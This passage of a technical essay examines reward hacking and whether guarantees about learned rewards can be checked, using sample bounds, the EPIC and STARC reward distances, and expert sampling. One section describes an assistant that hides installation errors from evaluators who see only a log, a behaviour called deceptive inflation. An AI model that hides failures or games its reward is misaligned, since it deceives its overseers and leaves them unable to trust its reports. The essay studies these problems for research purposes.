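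The right standard also depends on the stakes. If 300 independently trained systems all behave well, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, provided future systems come from the same process. Showing the same way that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million systems. Observed frequencies are good enough for a story-writing model, where a bad result does little harm and people can retrain the model, but they can't provide much assurance about a rare disaster. Marklund and colleagues concede that most known examples of reward hacking are benign, and that designers can usually fix them by changing the objective. But their argument concerns agents more capable than those in the examples, so this record is only weak evidence against it.

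A more direct experiment would measure how close real reward models come to the worst case. Researchers could take a gold model as the true reward and train several hundred reward models on its labels, varying the data, size and random starting point. They would keep the models with about the same mean squared error, ε², on the reference policy's responses. They would then optimise a policy against each with increasingly strong methods, while holding the coverage coefficient C fixed, and compare the actual error in the policy's estimated return with the bound √(C · ε²).

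With ε = 0.1 and C = 25, the bound is 0.5. If the actual error stayed near 0.05 however hard the optimiser searched, the worst-case bound would be a poor guide to trained reward models. If it rose towards 0.5, that would show that training really does produce errors like those in the proofs. The researchers should also plant a known error with the same ε² in some reward models to check that their search can find it, because a small measured error might only mean that the optimiser was weak.

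A second test would remove the limit on coverage and use an automated search for overrated text, as Kwa and colleagues did. Kwa and colleagues had no true reward for comparison, so they could measure only how high the learned reward went. With a gold model, researchers could measure the error itself, though people would have to check some of the results because the gold model's scores may be unreliable on very strange text. The researchers would also need to repeat both tests with more capable policies, since the behavior of the small networks in the traffic simulation did not indicate what the large ones would do.

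## Whether the assumptions can be checked

Each of these guarantees holds only under some condition, so even someone who accepts the worst case as the right standard may doubt that they are useful. Researchers disagree about how much evidence anyone can get that such conditions hold. Karwowski and colleagues think experts could estimate the angle between the proxy and true reward, even in large environments. Joar Skalse (2025), in a doctoral thesis on inverse reinforcement learning, is less hopeful about models of human behaviour and expects that no realistic model will ever be completely accurate.

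### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A learned reward can be wrong even when a policy trained on it behaves well, as *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out. Suppose people prefer A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. The agent goes to A, as people want, so watching it doesn't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the option people like least.

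Gleave and colleagues therefore compare the rewards themselves, using a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Simply subtracting one reward from the other would not work, since two rewards can look very different and still rank all policies the same way. EPIC first removes potential shaping by replacing R(s, a, s′), the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a, with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

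where the capital letters inside the brackets stand for randomly drawn states and actions. Any bonus attached to s or s′ cancels out. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, which makes their scale irrelevant. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), so it runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen and can stay put or move between the kitchen and the hall, with γ = 0.9. People want it in the kitchen. One proxy is the true reward shaped with a bonus of −10 for the kitchen, and the other adds 2 for each return to the kitchen. The table shows each reward before and after the adjustment, with all four moves weighted equally.

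| Move | True reward | Shaped proxy | Entry-bonus proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | 1 → 0.45 | 2 → 0.45 | 1 → 0 |
| Go to the hall | 1 → −0.45 | 11 → −0.45 | 1 → 0 |
| Stay in the hall | 0 → −0.45 | 0 → −0.45 | 0 → −1 |
| Return to the kitchen | 0 → 0.45 | −9 → 0.45 | 2 → 1 |

The shaped proxy's distance from the true reward is 0, even though it seems to reward the robot for leaving the kitchen. The entry-bonus proxy is at a distance of 0.38, though it looks closer to the true reward than the shaped proxy does. A robot that maximises the entry-bonus proxy walks back and forth between the rooms and gets a true return of 5.3 instead of 10.

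### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret from maximising the proxy is at most

16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward, and K measures how well the chosen transitions cover those that the two optimal policies make. The bound applies even in environments with different transition probabilities, as long as K is large enough for them. It can be very loose, though. For the entry-bonus proxy it comes to more than 170, and no policy's regret in this example can exceed 9.

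Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object to measuring the loss relative to ‖R‖. If the agent's actions make little difference, rewards can be large while the best and worst policies have nearly the same return. Even the worst policy's loss would then be negligible relative to ‖R‖. They instead measure the loss relative to the range, the gap between the highest and lowest possible true returns, and prove that EPIC gives no such bound.

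Their alternative is a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). The first step removes potential shaping and also any shifting of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leaves the action's average unchanged. The second divides the result by its size, and the third measures the distance between the two results. One way to carry out the first step is to replace R(s, a, s′) with the average, over next states S′, of

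R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′),

where V is the return from each state under any fixed policy.

Now take any two policies, where the proxy return of the second is at least as high as that of the first. Switching from the first to the second lowers the true return by at most

U × range × STARC distance,

where U depends on the environment and on the version of STARC, but not on the rewards. There is also a lower bound: for some such pair, the loss is at least another positive constant times the range times the distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. EPIC cannot have such a lower bound because it ignores the transition probabilities. If the next state were random whatever the agent did, regret would be zero for any pair of rewards.

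The size of U matters a good deal. In the kitchen example, suppose the fixed policy is to stay in whichever room the robot is in. The true reward then becomes −9 for leaving the kitchen and 9 for returning, and the entry-bonus proxy becomes −9 and 11. After scaling, these are 0.10 apart. If the shaping is instead removed by orthogonal projection, as Karwowski and colleagues do when they measure angles, the distance is 0.90. Both are valid STARC distances. The robot loses 53% of the range, so U must be at least 5.3 for the first distance, and a designer who took 0.10 to mean "at most 10% worse" would greatly underestimate the loss.

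In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual regret was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. The STARC distance was therefore the better predictor on average, but a guarantee also requires the constant U.

### Distances estimated from samples

Realistic environments are too large for an exact calculation, so engineers have to estimate these distances from samples. Skalse and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm. They estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, where the real distance is 0, and 1.71 between the true reward and its negative, where the real distance is 2. Sampling noise seems to have pulled both estimates towards 1.41, the value for unrelated rewards. They note that the estimates still ranked the rewards in the expected order. But a stopping rule needs the actual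 angle, and a distance of 0.90 corresponds to about 53°, which could make the rule stop training far too early on a perfect proxy.

The choice of transitions can cause worse errors. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage for a maze where an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, on the other side of the wall from the agent, where it is higher than at the goal. The next table compares Mirage with a reward learned from preferences.

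| | Learned reward | Mirage |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC distance, transitions from random behaviour | 0.069 | 0.017 |
| EPIC distance, transitions from an expert | 0.100 | 0.00005 |
| EPIC distance, transitions from a mixture | 0.057 | 0.397 |
| True return after training | −5.6 | −30.4 |

On two of the three sets of transitions, Mirage looked better than the learned reward. The third set, a mixture, exposed Mirage's flaw because the agent sometimes followed the expert round the wall and then wandered off. Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage for this reason, and warn that any black-box test can predict behaviour only on the transitions it includes. But they had put the bad spot there themselves, and someone testing a real reward model would not know whether a mixture had reached every such spot.

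A reward may fail a test with broad coverage because of transitions that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside their training distribution, where those rewards are inaccurate.

### What an engineer could measure

The guarantees in earlier sections depend on quite different conditions, and some would be much easier to test than others.

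| Condition | Data that would test it | If the condition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Few states are corrupt | Independent reward checks in states chosen uniformly at random | A quantiliser's regret can exceed its bound |
| The angle to the true reward is at most θ | True rewards for a broad sample of transitions | Early stopping may give no protection |
| The proxy has correlation r with the true reward on reference behaviour | True rewards for a random sample of what the reference policy does | The penalty is too weak, and the new policy may be worse than the reference policy |
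| The data cover a good policy | The reference policy's probabilities for that policy's responses | The regret bound becomes too large to be useful |
| The model of human choice is accurate | Choices by people whose preferences the researchers already know | The learned reward may stay wrong however much data people provide |
| The mentor is safe | Records of the mentor taking over in situations the agent created | The agent may repeat any harm the mentor has caused |

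The coverage condition is unusual because a designer can test it for a particular policy without knowing the true rewards. A language model's developers can calculate how likely the reference policy is to give any response. They can also estimate the coverage coefficient of the policy they end up with, but not the best policy's, because they don't know which policy that is.

Even this estimate can miss rare responses. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, one response in 100,000 accounted for a chi-squared divergence of 100 million. An engineer who sampled 10,000 responses from the new policy would have about a 90% chance of missing it and concluding that the policy had hardly changed.

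The condition on human choice is the hardest to test. Skalse argues in the thesis that a full account of how preferences relate to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. An experimenter can test a model without such an account by giving people a goal, such as landing a simulated spacecraft on a marked pad, and checking how well the model infers it from their behaviour. This only tests how people pursue assigned goals, so a designer would have to assume that they pursue their own in much the same way.

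### Why the tests are circular

Most of these tests require access to the true reward, at least for a sample of cases. If designers could easily obtain it in every case, they wouldn't need to learn a reward. If they have only a substitute, the test measures agreement with that substitute.

The same problem arises in experiments on reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model to stand in for the true reward, but they did not train a language model on it because they had found that it, too, could be hacked with enough optimisation.

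When access to the true reward is limited, one option Gleave and colleagues suggest is to query it enough to build a good approximation, then compare many learned rewards with that approximation. If the approximation is within ε of the true reward in EPIC distance, and a learned reward is within D of the approximation, the learned reward is within D + ε of the true reward. The same queries can then be used for many tests, but someone still has to establish ε.

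The other approach is to train reward models by several methods and see which ones agree. A large group of models that agree seems more likely to be correct if each method makes its own mistakes. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the methods learned from the same people, since the models may share those people's errors.

The mentor guarantee does not rely on numerical rewards, but checking its assumptions is still circular, because somebody has to recognise harm in the mentor's record, including harm that the mentor did not notice.

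### When evaluators see only the log

A perfect test result can still be wrong if the people judging the sample can't see everything that happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that installs software while evaluators see only a log. The assistant can keep error messages out of the log by redirecting them. When the log shows nothing, the evaluators can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried the installation.

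Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time. A success is worth 3, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −5 (because nobody repairs it), and no attempt 0. The evaluators believe that an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, so they value it at −0.5.

| Policy | Return as evaluators judge it | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt, and show errors | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Attempt, and hide errors | 1.25 | −1.00 |
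| Don't attempt | −0.50 | 0.00 |

Training on these judgements leads the assistant to hide errors. Hiding them would stop being worthwhile only if the evaluators put the chance of a concealed failure above 20%.

The evaluators' belief that 10% of silent logs hide a failure may be exactly right for the reference policy. For example, 29 typical runs might contain ten successes, nine visible failures, nine runs with no attempt and one hidden failure, so one of the ten silent logs hides a failure. To measure the proxy's correlation with the true reward, a designer might ask the same evaluators to score a fresh sample. The learned reward reproduces their judgements, so the measured correlation is 1, and the formula of Laidlaw and colleagues sets the penalty to zero. The actual correlation is 0.90, for which the formula gives a penalty strength of 0.44 times the proxy's standard deviation.

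The evaluators' belief becomes wrong once training changes how often the assistant hides errors. Lang and colleagues note that evaluators would give correct feedback on average if they knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly, but they consider those conditions unrealistic.

They also prove that if training on such feedback favours a policy that is not truly optimal over one that is, the favoured policy has at least one of two faults. One is "deceptive inflation", where the policy leads evaluators to overrate it by more than they would overrate the best policy. The other is "overjustification", where the policy gives up true return to avoid being underrated, as when an assistant fills the log with unwanted detail to show that it did the work. The theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation.

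A correct model of what the evaluators believe helps only sometimes. Suppose that when they see a success, they think there is a 10% chance that the assistant redirected its errors. The true reward for a success is 3 whether or not it did. But a reward of 2 for success with errors visible and 12 for success with errors redirected also averages 3 under their beliefs, so it fits every judgement equally well. Maximising this reward would again lead the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty "ambiguity", and more judgements of the same logs cannot reduce it.

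In three of four small simulations, a learner given the correct belief model found the best policy where standard training had failed, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred return. The belief model therefore doesn't have to be exact, but someone has to find out what evaluators believe and check that their observations leave no ambiguity.

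Inspecting the computer instead of the log would settle the question more directly. One run in 29 contains a hidden failure, so inspecting 100 runs would have a 97% chance of revealing at least one. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few full observations, which are hard to get, with many partial ones, which are easy to get.

### How far expert judgement can go

This supports the reply that careful judgement of a small sample may be enough. Sampling works well for averages that don't depend on rare cases. If 400 randomly chosen pairs of proxy and true reward have a correlation of 0.90, and both rewards are roughly normal, the actual correlation is probably between 0.88 and 0.92. If 3,000 randomly chosen states include no corrupt ones, we can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, which is enough for the quantiliser's regret bound of 0.06 per step. The sampling has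 to be uniform over all states, though, so checking the states a robot usually visits won't be enough.

For best-of-N sampling, expert checks can even support a complete guarantee. Suppose experts check n random responses from the reference policy and the learned reward is correct for all of them. With 95% confidence, it is wrong for at most about 3/n of all responses. If no error exceeds B, the mean squared error is at most 3B²/n, and the change-of-measure bound limits the error in a policy's estimated return to

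√(3CB²/n),

where C is the coverage coefficient. Best-of-10 has a coefficient of at most 10 by construction, so nobody has to estimate it.

| Coverage coefficient C | Largest possible error B | Checks needed for an error of at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 3 billion |

Many companies could afford the checks in the first row. Real reward models would also make small errors throughout the sample, which would add to the bound. The prompts would have to resemble those that users send. The number of checks grows in proportion to C because stronger optimisation can exploit rarer errors. It also grows with the square of B, so the method is impractical if a single mistake could be a thousand times worse than an ordinary one.

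A designer who doesn't limit C can easily miss the error that matters. In the original best-of-N example, the overrated response turns up once in 10,000 draws, so a sample of 3,000 would miss it 74% of the time. If a sample that missed it included at least one of the good responses, the measured correlation would be exactly 1 instead of 0.73. Best-of-100,000 draws far more responses than the experts checked, so it almost always finds the one they missed.

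Experts could instead examine what the trained system produces. In this example, checking the chosen response once would reveal the problem. This test is sensible when mistakes are visible and reversible. It would miss failures that the evaluators can't see, and it comes too late if the first mistake is a disaster. The designer also has to repeat the test after each correction, because retraining may lead the policy to an error that nobody has checked.
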